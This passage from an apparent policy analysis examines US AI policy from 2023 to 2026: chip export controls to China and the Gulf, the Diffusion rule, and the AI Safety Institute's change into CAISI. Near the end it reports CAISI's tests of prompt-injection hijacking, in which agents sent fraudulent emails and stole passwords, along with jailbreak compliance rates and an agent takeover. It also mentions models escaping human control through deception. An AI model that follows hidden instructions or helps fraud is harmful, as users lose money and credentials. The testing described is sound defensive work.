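The clear break with Biden's policy came on December 8, 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. He had met Xi Jinping in South Korea five weeks earlier. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the limit that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in 2022. Trump said the sales would protect national security, create American jobs and keep the country's lead in AI. Nvidia's newest chips,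 the Blackwell series, remained off limits.

In January 2026, BIS began to consider each license application separately, subject to security conditions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. It also explains that the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia brings them into the United States before they go on to China. Importing them first has a legal advantage, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports.

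The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, but in early November 2026 around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these older chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

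This is the best evidence so far on the argument for dependence, and it is mostly unfavourable. Chinese companies wanted the chips, as Sacks and Lutnick had expected, but Beijing did not let them choose freely. Beijing's reaction may show that Lutnick had identified something it fears, but a plan to make another country dependent won't work if that country's government sees what is happening and can stop it. Sacks's fear that Huawei would have the market largely to itself may now come true even though the United States was willing to sell.

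The H200 decision is better evidence than the H20 reversal that officials' beliefs about AGI shaped policy, because it is hard to imagine an official who expected a decisive race to AGI agreeing to it. But the decision also followed a summit with Xi and a long campaign by Nvidia, and the evidence does not show whether beliefs, diplomacy or lobbying mattered most.

It also weakens a claim Buchanan made to ChinaTalk in late 2025. He said that the Biden controls had survived despite Nvidia's dislike of them, and that a growing bipartisan consensus was proving stronger than lobbying. Trump approved H200 sales to China within weeks, and Buchanan's claim has since proved more accurate about Congress than about the White House.

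### November 2026: renting chips, and the summit in Shenzhen

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia. In mid-November 2026, BIS issued a rule to restrict this. The official reason was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls (BIS, 2026).

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that a US rule now requires a licence for any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers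 will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement if they report every month. The rule also formally cancelled Biden's Diffusion rule.

According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The unusual wording suggests that Lutnick's department wanted to distance itself from the rule. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* reported that week that the cabinet was divided over how to handle advanced chips reaching China. Bessent's department was now tightening the controls, although he had helped to trade away the H20 restriction in 2025.

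Sacks's departure in March may have made this easier. Platformer called him a vocal supporter of looser chip controls and expected a push for tighter ones as people like him lost influence. But a scandal at Nvidia was a more immediate cause. Huang had resigned the week before, after admitting a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a background of worldwide attention to diverted chips and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. None of these factors has much to do with AGI timelines.

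The rule also doesn't fit a simple trade-bargaining explanation, in which the United States loosens its controls whenever talks go well. It tightened controls, and it took effect on November 19, the day Trump had dinner with Xi during a summit in Shenzhen.

Trump was less strict. He told Fox News in Shenzhen that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, because by then the company would "have something else", according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). This is in effect the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (Diniar, 2026) reports that Trump did not want to tell a company like Nvidia that it could make chips but not sell them. Trump also claimed that Blackwell was about ten years ahead of any other chip. If he was right, selling it in 2028 would give away most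 of that lead.

By November 30, Trump had ruled out letting China have Blackwell chips, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). He may have changed his mind, or meant only that China could not have them yet.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, and Trump claimed some of the credit. "We have to protect our geniuses," he told CNBC, in an interview reproduced in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Few executives have such access, but it does not always get Nvidia what it wants. It had not saved the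 H20 in April 2025, and the government issued the rule on rented chips only days before Huang came back.

At the hearing Huang acknowledged for the first time that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export controls. His admission fits poorly with his earlier claim that the controls had failed by pushing China to develop its own chips, since people rarely smuggle what they can easily buy at home. But it supports the criticism that the government cannot enforce the controls, which Buchanan has taken seriously.

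In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire, who belonged to Buchanan's small group in 2021, described how the evasion may have worked. The October 2023 rule barred sales to companies with headquarters in China. Three weeks later, according to New York Times reporting he cites, a new Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it received billions of dollars in financing and spent the money on AI chips, which suppliers could ship without a licence because on paper Megaspeed was not Chinese. Nvidia reportedly put it on a "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies went on supplying it.

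Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire complained that Huang could not or would not say how many chips Megaspeed had received, which investigators need to judge the damage.

Senators of both parties were hostile. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the committee, said that the race with China was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A year earlier, Sriram Krishnan had called market share the metric of that race. Scott wanted the door to advanced chips "slammed shut", a policy similar to that of the Biden officials, but his opening statement was about national security and made no prediction about AGI like Buchanan's. Senior Republicans in both houses have opposed Trump's chip sales, so it is also hard to describe the sales as simply Republican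 policy.

McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year that would strengthen the controls. One, the MATCH Act, would restrict more chipmaking machines, including all of the Dutch company ASML's immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. If it became law at the end of December, the ban would last until at least the middle of 2028, about half a year before the end of Trump's term.

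## Exports to other countries and the push for adoption

Controls on China alone could not stop Chinese companies from buying American chips through subsidiaries in other countries or renting them in someone else's data centre. In January 2025, Biden's officials tried to stop both by regulating chip sales to the whole world. Trump's officials abandoned that rule four months later and set out to sell American AI as widely as possible. Both administrations wanted other countries to use American AI, but they differed mainly over what they would give up to achieve that.

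### How the Diffusion rule worked

BIS issued the Diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. American chip controls had previously targeted China and a few other countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how, under the new rule, the government would also decide how many chips friendlier countries could buy, where companies could install the chips and how companies had to protect them.

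Exporting advanced chips to any country now required a licence, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes three tiers of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan | Almost no limits | Almost no limits |
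| 2 | Most of the world, including Poland, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states | A cap for each country, with higher limits for trusted companies | Only for companies from Tier 1, in secure data centres |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and about twenty others | Existing restrictions stay | None |

The cap for each Tier 2 country was 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, enough for roughly 50,000 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. A government could double its cap by bringing its export controls, clean energy and technology security into line with American policy, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, and the White House expected the great majority of orders to be that small.

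Companies that met strict security standards could far exceed the caps. A company from a Tier 2 country could apply for "national" trusted status and buy the equivalent of 320,000 chips over two years. A company from Tier 1 could apply for "universal" status, which let it build data centres in most of the world as long as it kept most of its computing power in Tier 1. An American company with a million chips, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside Tier 1, but no more than 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country.

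The security standards covered who owned a data centre, who worked there and where its equipment came from. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* adds that operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the government's strictest standard for unclassified data in the cloud. Buyers who wanted to use the rule's exceptions also could not rent the chips to Chinese or other Tier 3 companies for training advanced models.

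The limits on model weights were new. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. A thief can also send them abroad in moments, which is much harder to do with chips. The rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open models, and also any closed model weaker than the best open one, because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. BIS claimed authority even over models that foreign companies trained abroad, if the chips used to train them depended on American technology. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this.

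### What the rule implied about the pace of AI

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security began its explanation of the rule by noting that AI had improved strikingly over the past decade, and that improvements "may continue" as developers made models larger and more efficient. It then warned that better models could help people without special training make weapons of mass destruction, and could strengthen cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The passage does not forecast AGI, and none of the dangers it lists requires AGI. Biden had been equally cautious about the pace of progress in his 2024 memorandum.

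The limits are better evidence of what officials expected. BIS set them for trusted Tier 2 companies so that their largest chip clusters would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. A year's lead matters much more if AI is improving very quickly than if it is becoming an ordinary product. So the officials who wrote the rule probably expected fast progress, but they could have wanted that lead without expecting AGI.

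BIS also set the country caps only as far as 2027. That covers most of the period in which Ben Buchanan expected AGI, so the dates might reflect a belief like his. But BIS said it chose them because companies needed some predictability and the industry was changing too fast to set limits for later years.

### The rescission

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to replace it.

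The complaint about second-tier status was reasonable. Poland, a NATO member, was in the same tier as countries that the US regarded as smuggling risks, and the European Commission had objected as soon as the rule came out. None of the stated reasons concerned AGI. An official who expected AGI within three years could also have thought the rule clumsy, but would probably have tried to fix it first or at least hurried to replace it, and the promised replacement took eighteen months.

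Trump's officials still tried to keep chips from China. On the day of the rescission, BIS also published guidance on how companies could avoid supplying smugglers, and warned them about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. These warnings concerned existing law and did not limit how many chips a friendly country could buy.

The party account is weaker here because two of Trump's aims conflicted. He wanted less regulation, but he had also ordered officials to find and close loopholes in export controls. In January 2025 Gibson Dunn said companies should start preparing for the rule, because it expected the second aim to keep enough of it in place to make that worthwhile. Companies were also divided. Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out, while Anthropic urged the government to keep it and make parts of it stricter.

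### Chips for the Gulf

When BIS announced that it was rescinding Biden's rule, Trump was in Riyadh at the start of a tour of Gulf states that wanted far more chips than the rule's caps allowed. David Sacks, also in Riyadh, complained that the rule had restricted the spread of American technology to friendly countries. Two days later, the US and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies. The timing suggests that officials wanted to remove the rule to allow these deals, regardless of what they thought about AGI.

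The chips were slow to follow. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state company, but limited each to the equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell chips. A year later Qatar got a larger deal. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) sets out exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The deal's security conditions cover access to the buildings, remote use of the chips and the identity of customers, and BIS is to monitor compliance.

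Biden's rule might not have prevented this deal. QAI could have applied for national trusted status, and American companies could have used their universal status to build in Qatar. But the deal is measured in chips rather than processing power, so it could involve much more computing than the same number of chips provided in January 2025.

Biden's officials had also negotiated over AI in the Gulf. In 2024 they were involved in talks that led Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. But the Diffusion rule would have replaced such bargaining with published conditions that any company could try to meet. Trump went back to negotiating country by country, which makes it easier to ask for something unrelated to AI in return. The Commerce Department presented the Qatari deal as a follow-up to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2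 trillion that Trump had agreed in May 2025, and pointed out that the US sells more to Qatar than it buys.

Private interests may have mattered too. Two weeks before the Emirati agreement, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by Trump's family announced that an Emirati state-backed fund would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. A New York Times investigation found no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded one deal for the other. It is hard to infer what officials believed about AI from the Gulf agreements, because there were so many other reasons to make them.

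### The Action Plan and the export programme

Trump launched the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, at an event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast. The plan's three parts covered faster innovation, more data centres and power, and AI diplomacy and security. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, called the event a victory lap for "accelerationists", who want companies to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible, and named Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios as the officials pushing that approach. She also reported an accelerationist argument that if superintelligence is inevitable, America had better get there first. Someone who takes superintelligence seriously could support the plan for that reason, so support for it is weak evidence of scepticism about AGI.

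The plan kept more of Biden's approach than the event suggested. It called for closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, checking where exported chips end up, and having the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that stricter equipment controls were "not a partisan issue", because they were in Trump's plan, but that the administration hadn't introduced them yet.

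On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. According to a Commerce Department notice in the Federal Register (2025), groups of companies had to propose packages with five layers: chips and other hardware, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for a particular use such as health care or farming. Switching to a Chinese supplier later will be harder for a government that has bought all five layers from one group than for one that has bought only chips. The programme can support sales with government loans, loan guarantees, investment and insurance against political risk, but companies must still obey the export controls.

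The programme started slowly. The department asked for comments in October 2025 and invited proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026. It received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). David Fogel, an official, said this was three times what the department had expected, but officials also warned that they did not have enough staff for this much commercial diplomacy, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

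On November 16, 2026, nearly sixteen months after the order, the department chose the first 33 groups. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. A second phase, which opened for applications on November 30, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers. This makes the programme more practical but weakens the original idea of selling complete systems.

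So far, the programme has produced a list of approved sellers, and it is too early to say whether it will win America a larger share of the market. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The software company Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. It therefore did not need the programme to sell abroad, though it might find new customers through it.

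### Two ways of keeping score

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the US and China are in three competitions over AI. The first is to build the best models, where he thought compute helped most. The second is to spread AI around the world and win markets, including in developing countries. The third is to use AI for national security, which he had in mind when he compared AI to the tank.

Biden's officials also wanted to win foreign markets. The White House wrote in January 2025 that it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", a view close to Krishnan's. Trump's order creating the export programme, as quoted by CyberScoop, has much the same aim, that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide".

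The two administrations would have disagreed when these aims conflicted. If an American company wanted to build one of the world's largest data centres in Abu Dhabi because power is cheap there, the project would increase the market share of American chips and keep Chinese ones out. But it could also weaken the US lead in frontier AI, because another government might seize the chips, steal the weights or use its control over the electricity as leverage. The 7% limit on computing power in any one Tier 2 country was a compromise between those aims. The company could still build abroad, but the White House wanted to keep "frontier training at home".

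Few officials explicitly connected their preferred measure to a forecast of AGI. Buchanan came closest when he told Ezra Klein that AGI was coming soon and that America therefore had to stay ahead. In 2025, Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI and defined the race by market share. The two views fit together well, but he expressed them on separate occasions, within about a month of each other. The officials who ran the export programme did not mention AGI when they explained it. William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary for trade, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that America's continued leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. Because his job is to promote exports, he would probably have said something similar about other products.

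### Adoption inside the government

Both administrations also wanted the government itself to use AI more. Biden's 2024 memorandum ordered the national security agencies to adopt it faster. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the military and intelligence agencies had used some AI for decades, but that the test was how quickly they could start using the newest commercial models, including on classified systems. He compared this to redesigning factories for electricity, and thought the US needed someone like Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built its nuclear navy. He said his team had only begun this work when it left in January 2025, and he worried that the intelligence agencies had since lost many of the people who understood AI best.

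In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced Biden's rules on civilian agencies' use of AI. The new rules cut some requirements but kept the chief AI officers whom Biden had required agencies to appoint, and the special safeguards for uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The Action Plan then called for giving frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply agencies with their models for $1 for the first year.

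Support for adopting AI is a poor test of what an official believes about AGI, because there are good reasons for it whether or not AGI is near. Sceptics expect most of the benefits of AI to come from making better use of existing systems, while people who expect AGI soon will want agencies to practise on today's models before much more powerful ones arrive.

### What was new

The push for adoption and the wish to sell American AI abroad were changes of emphasis, and by late 2026 the same was true of much of the policy on chips reaching China through other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its November rule on rented chips, restricts what the Diffusion rule would have restricted, for similar stated reasons, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The five countries it treats as smuggling risks were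 all in Biden's second tier, and the commerce secretary can add more. This partial return to Biden's approach followed the scandal at Nvidia, so it does not show that officials had changed their minds about AGI.

Other changes were larger. Biden's officials set conditions on foreign sales. Trump's do too, but they also offer to help finance the sales and send diplomats to find buyers. Trump's officials dropped the idea that the US should limit the total computing power in friendly countries, and their November 2026 rule did not restore it. That rule also formally removed the limits on exporting model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

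The caps and the limits on weights were the parts of the Diffusion rule that depended most on the belief that a year's lead in frontier AI was worth the lost sales. Trump's officials dropped both and kept or revived measures that make sense even if AGI is far away. The beliefs account would predict this pattern. But the caps were also what chipmakers and the Gulf states most wanted removed, so the interests account predicts much the same pattern.

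## Model testing: from the AI Safety Institute to its 2025 replacement

On its first day, the Trump administration ended the requirement that companies tell the government about their largest AI models, but it kept the office that tests them. Trump had promised more than a year earlier to cancel the order that imposed this requirement, before he hired David Sacks or Sriram Krishnan. He had made no such promise about the testing office, so his advisers' beliefs could more easily affect what happened to it.

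### What Biden's order required

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president some control over industry for national defence. The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start collecting reports from any company that was building, or planned to build, one of the largest AI models. Each company had to describe its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

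The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department set its own threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real training runs are much less efficient. No publicly known model had crossed the main threshold when Biden signed the order. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about a fifth of that threshold.

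Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, issued guidance on testing, the order required companies to report only the tests they had chosen to run. It also gave the government no power to stop a release. Platformer later made the order sound stricter than it was by writing that it instructed companies to perform safety tests and share the results before releasing new models.

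Commerce began collecting reports in early 2024. That September BIS proposed making them quarterly, but it never finished the rule. The department also never finished another rule the order called for, that would have required American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models. Trump's officials returned to part of that problem in their November 2026 rule on rented chips.

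### What the institute did

The order gave NIST many tasks but did not mention an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days later and put it inside NIST. Revoking the order therefore did not abolish the institute, although it removed much of the institute's work programme.

Companies had to send the reports, but they could refuse to let the institute test their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access. According to *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, the agreements let it see new models and suggest improvements before release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 40 cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The testers also measured how well the models could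 develop software and AI, an ability that would have to improve a great deal before a takeoff could begin.

The institute also wrote voluntary guidelines for companies. A draft from January 2025 covered the use of AI to make biological weapons, as well as more familiar harms, such as sexual images of children. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024, while Britain started its own institute with £100 million.

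### Present harms and AI still to come

Most of Biden's order concerned AI that already existed. It opened with fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, and its eight principles included protecting workers, consumers, civil rights and privacy. Two days after Biden signed it, Vice President Kamala Harris presented it in London at an event about the potential catastrophes of future AI. According to an Associated Press article in Fortune (2024), she gave the example of an old man thrown off his health plan by a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential for him". She accepted that governments had to consider threats to humanity's survival, but wanted them to deal with "the full spectrum of AI risk".

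The reporting duty was aimed further into the future, with a threshold above any known model. The order defined the models of concern partly by whether they could escape human control through deception, and companies had to report any tests for self-replication. The Energy Department was to build tools to assess AI's existing abilities and "near-term extrapolations" of them.

The order never mentions AGI, and none of this required a forecast of it. But the officials who wrote this part must have thought AI might soon become much more capable, because otherwise the duty would have applied to almost nobody.

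Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, had thought carefully about AI well past AGI. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that captures its energy. His odds are evidence that the institute hired people who took extreme outcomes seriously, but he did not think such outcomes were likely soon.

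### From the revocation to the new name

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 Biden orders and memoranda. Its opening section criticizes diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI. MeriTalk reported in December 2024 that agencies had finished more than 100 tasks under the AI order, and the revocation could not undo that work.

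Three days later Trump signed an order devoted to AI. As published in the Federal Register, it made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. It directed Michael Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any measures that hindered that aim. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or cancel those measures. The order does not name specific measures, and it mentions neither AGI nor the institute.

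The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), calls Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and objects to "ideological bias" in AI. Neither complaint concerns AGI. Trump was selective about what he cancelled. *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025) reports that he kept an order from Biden's last week in office that offered federal land for AI data centres. He replaced it with his own in July.

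The institute's future was uncertain for the next few months. Elizabeth Kelly, its director, left in early February. Reuters reported that none of the institute's staff would join the American delegation to the Paris summit, where JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Later that month NIST was expected to dismiss about 500 recent hires, which could have destroyed the institute, but the eventual cuts were much smaller. In March, WIRED reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and included a request to reduce "ideological bias" in models.

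On June 3, Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick's accusation of censorship and regulation is also hard to match with anything the institute had done, since it had no power to regulate and its guidelines were optional.

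### The two mandates

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | The same |
| Power over companies | None; tests by voluntary agreement | None; tests by voluntary agreement |
| Dangers to test for | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; models that act maliciously on their own or build other dangerous models | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
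| Foreign AI | Not a main task | Compare it with American AI; look for back doors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | A network of safety institutes to develop shared tests | Oppose "burdensome" foreign rules; make American standards dominant |
| Leadership and staff | Elizabeth Kelly, director from February 2024 to February 2025 | No director or staff numbers in the June 2025 announcement |
| Budget | Up to $10 million for 2024 | No figure in the June 2025 announcement |

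The dangers listed for AISI come from Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which also made AISI the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. Lutnick gave CAISI that role in almost the same words, so MacKenzie said the change continued the institute's core mission in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. But by July Carvao had concluded that the change shifted the focus from long-term risks and public accountability to speed and competition.

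MacKenzie is right about the testing of American models for weapons and cyber risks, but Carvao has the better case on what Lutnick's statement left out. It does not mention models that escape human control or help build their successors, the dangers most closely connected with AGI and a takeoff. Officials who thought a takeoff was a fantasy would have dropped exactly these dangers, and the statement's use of the word "demonstrable" suggests an intent to exclude speculative risks.

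But the words "such as" left CAISI free to examine other dangers, and the Action Plan that followed in July called for research into controlling AI systems. The omission is therefore only moderate evidence that beliefs about AGI shaped the new mandate.

The office's survival is also hard to explain by officials' beliefs about AGI, because an administration sure that frontier AI posed no unusual danger could have closed it. Companies had reasons to want it kept, since it could give them classified advice about weapons that they could not get elsewhere and had no power to punish them. In October 2024, dozens of companies and other organisations had asked Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. Companies' interests therefore explain why the office survived, while Republicans' dislike of the word "safety" explains its new name.

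### What CAISI published in 2025

CAISI's largest evaluation, published on September 30, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Some tests measured hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

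When the testers used a common trick to get round the models' safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models' answers.

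These results are useful to anyone choosing a model, but they also helped a government trying to sell American AI. Lutnick cited them as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, and rated it the most capable Chinese model so far, but less capable than the leading American models.

CAISI also tested American systems. In September it reported that its staff had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attempt could take over the agent about half the time and reach the websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Staff at the old institute had published improved methods for testing whether agents could be hijacked in January 2025, three days before Trump took office, so the change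 of name did not interrupt this work. Most of what CAISI published in 2025 concerned present risks. Its reviews of new American models became much more important in 2026.

### A promise older than the advisers

Trump first promised to cancel Biden's order on December 2, 2023, at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, about a month after Biden signed it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* quotes him as pledging that "on day one" he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. He had claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary was using AI for censorship, but he did not say that the order was based on a mistaken forecast.

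The pledge became part of the Republican platform that party delegates adopted on July 15, 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave another explanation in *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*. He thought the party was reacting to Biden making sweeping AI policy in a 110-page order without waiting for Congress.

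The decision to revoke the order was therefore public a year before Trump chose Sacks, and some twenty months before Sacks and Krishnan made their best-known attacks on the idea of imminent AGI. Because the decision came first, those attacks cannot have caused it, and the explanation that new advisers talked Trump out of Biden's policy fails the hoop test here.

Investors had Trump's attention before the platform came out. Marc Andreessen had criticised the government's scrutiny of models above a compute threshold. Fortune reported that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had discussed the party's proposals with Trump at a dinner. Trump had also appeared in June on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. These conversations may explain why the platform's complaint was about harm to innovation, when Trump had talked mainly about censorship. But they came months after Cedar Rapids. Andreessen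 also said he worried that heavy regulation would hold America back while China raced ahead.

Trump could have kept his promise to cancel Biden's order and still restored the reporting duty in one of his own, without the parts on discrimination that his party disliked. His January 23 order left such choices largely to Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser, and they did not bring the duty back. If beliefs about AGI affected this part of the policy, they probably did so by giving the new officials little reason to keep any part of Biden's order.

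### What the advisers had said before taking office

Someone who thinks beliefs explain the policy change can reply that Trump picked people who already thought AGI was far off, and that their August 2025 posts only stated an old view. If so, what they said before they had a policy to defend should show some sign of that view.

Sacks had opposed Biden's order from the start. *OpenAI’s nightmare* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his reaction to its announcement, in which he wrote that America's one unparalleled asset was innovation in AI, driven by a "completely free and unregulated market for software development", and that this "just ended". Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Crypto-AI Czar Is Longtime Critic of Tech Regulation* (2024) also describes him as a longtime sceptic of regulation. His opposition predated the job, which suggests it was sincere, but his argument was about markets.

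Sacks had sounded worried about AGI itself. In a since-deleted post, he said he favoured faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's declared mission to create AGI. He thought the mission was good if it motivated staff to make better products. "To the extent it might actually succeed, it's a reason for concern," he added, according to Goldman. In December 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #94* listed Sacks among people who might be worried about AI killing everyone.

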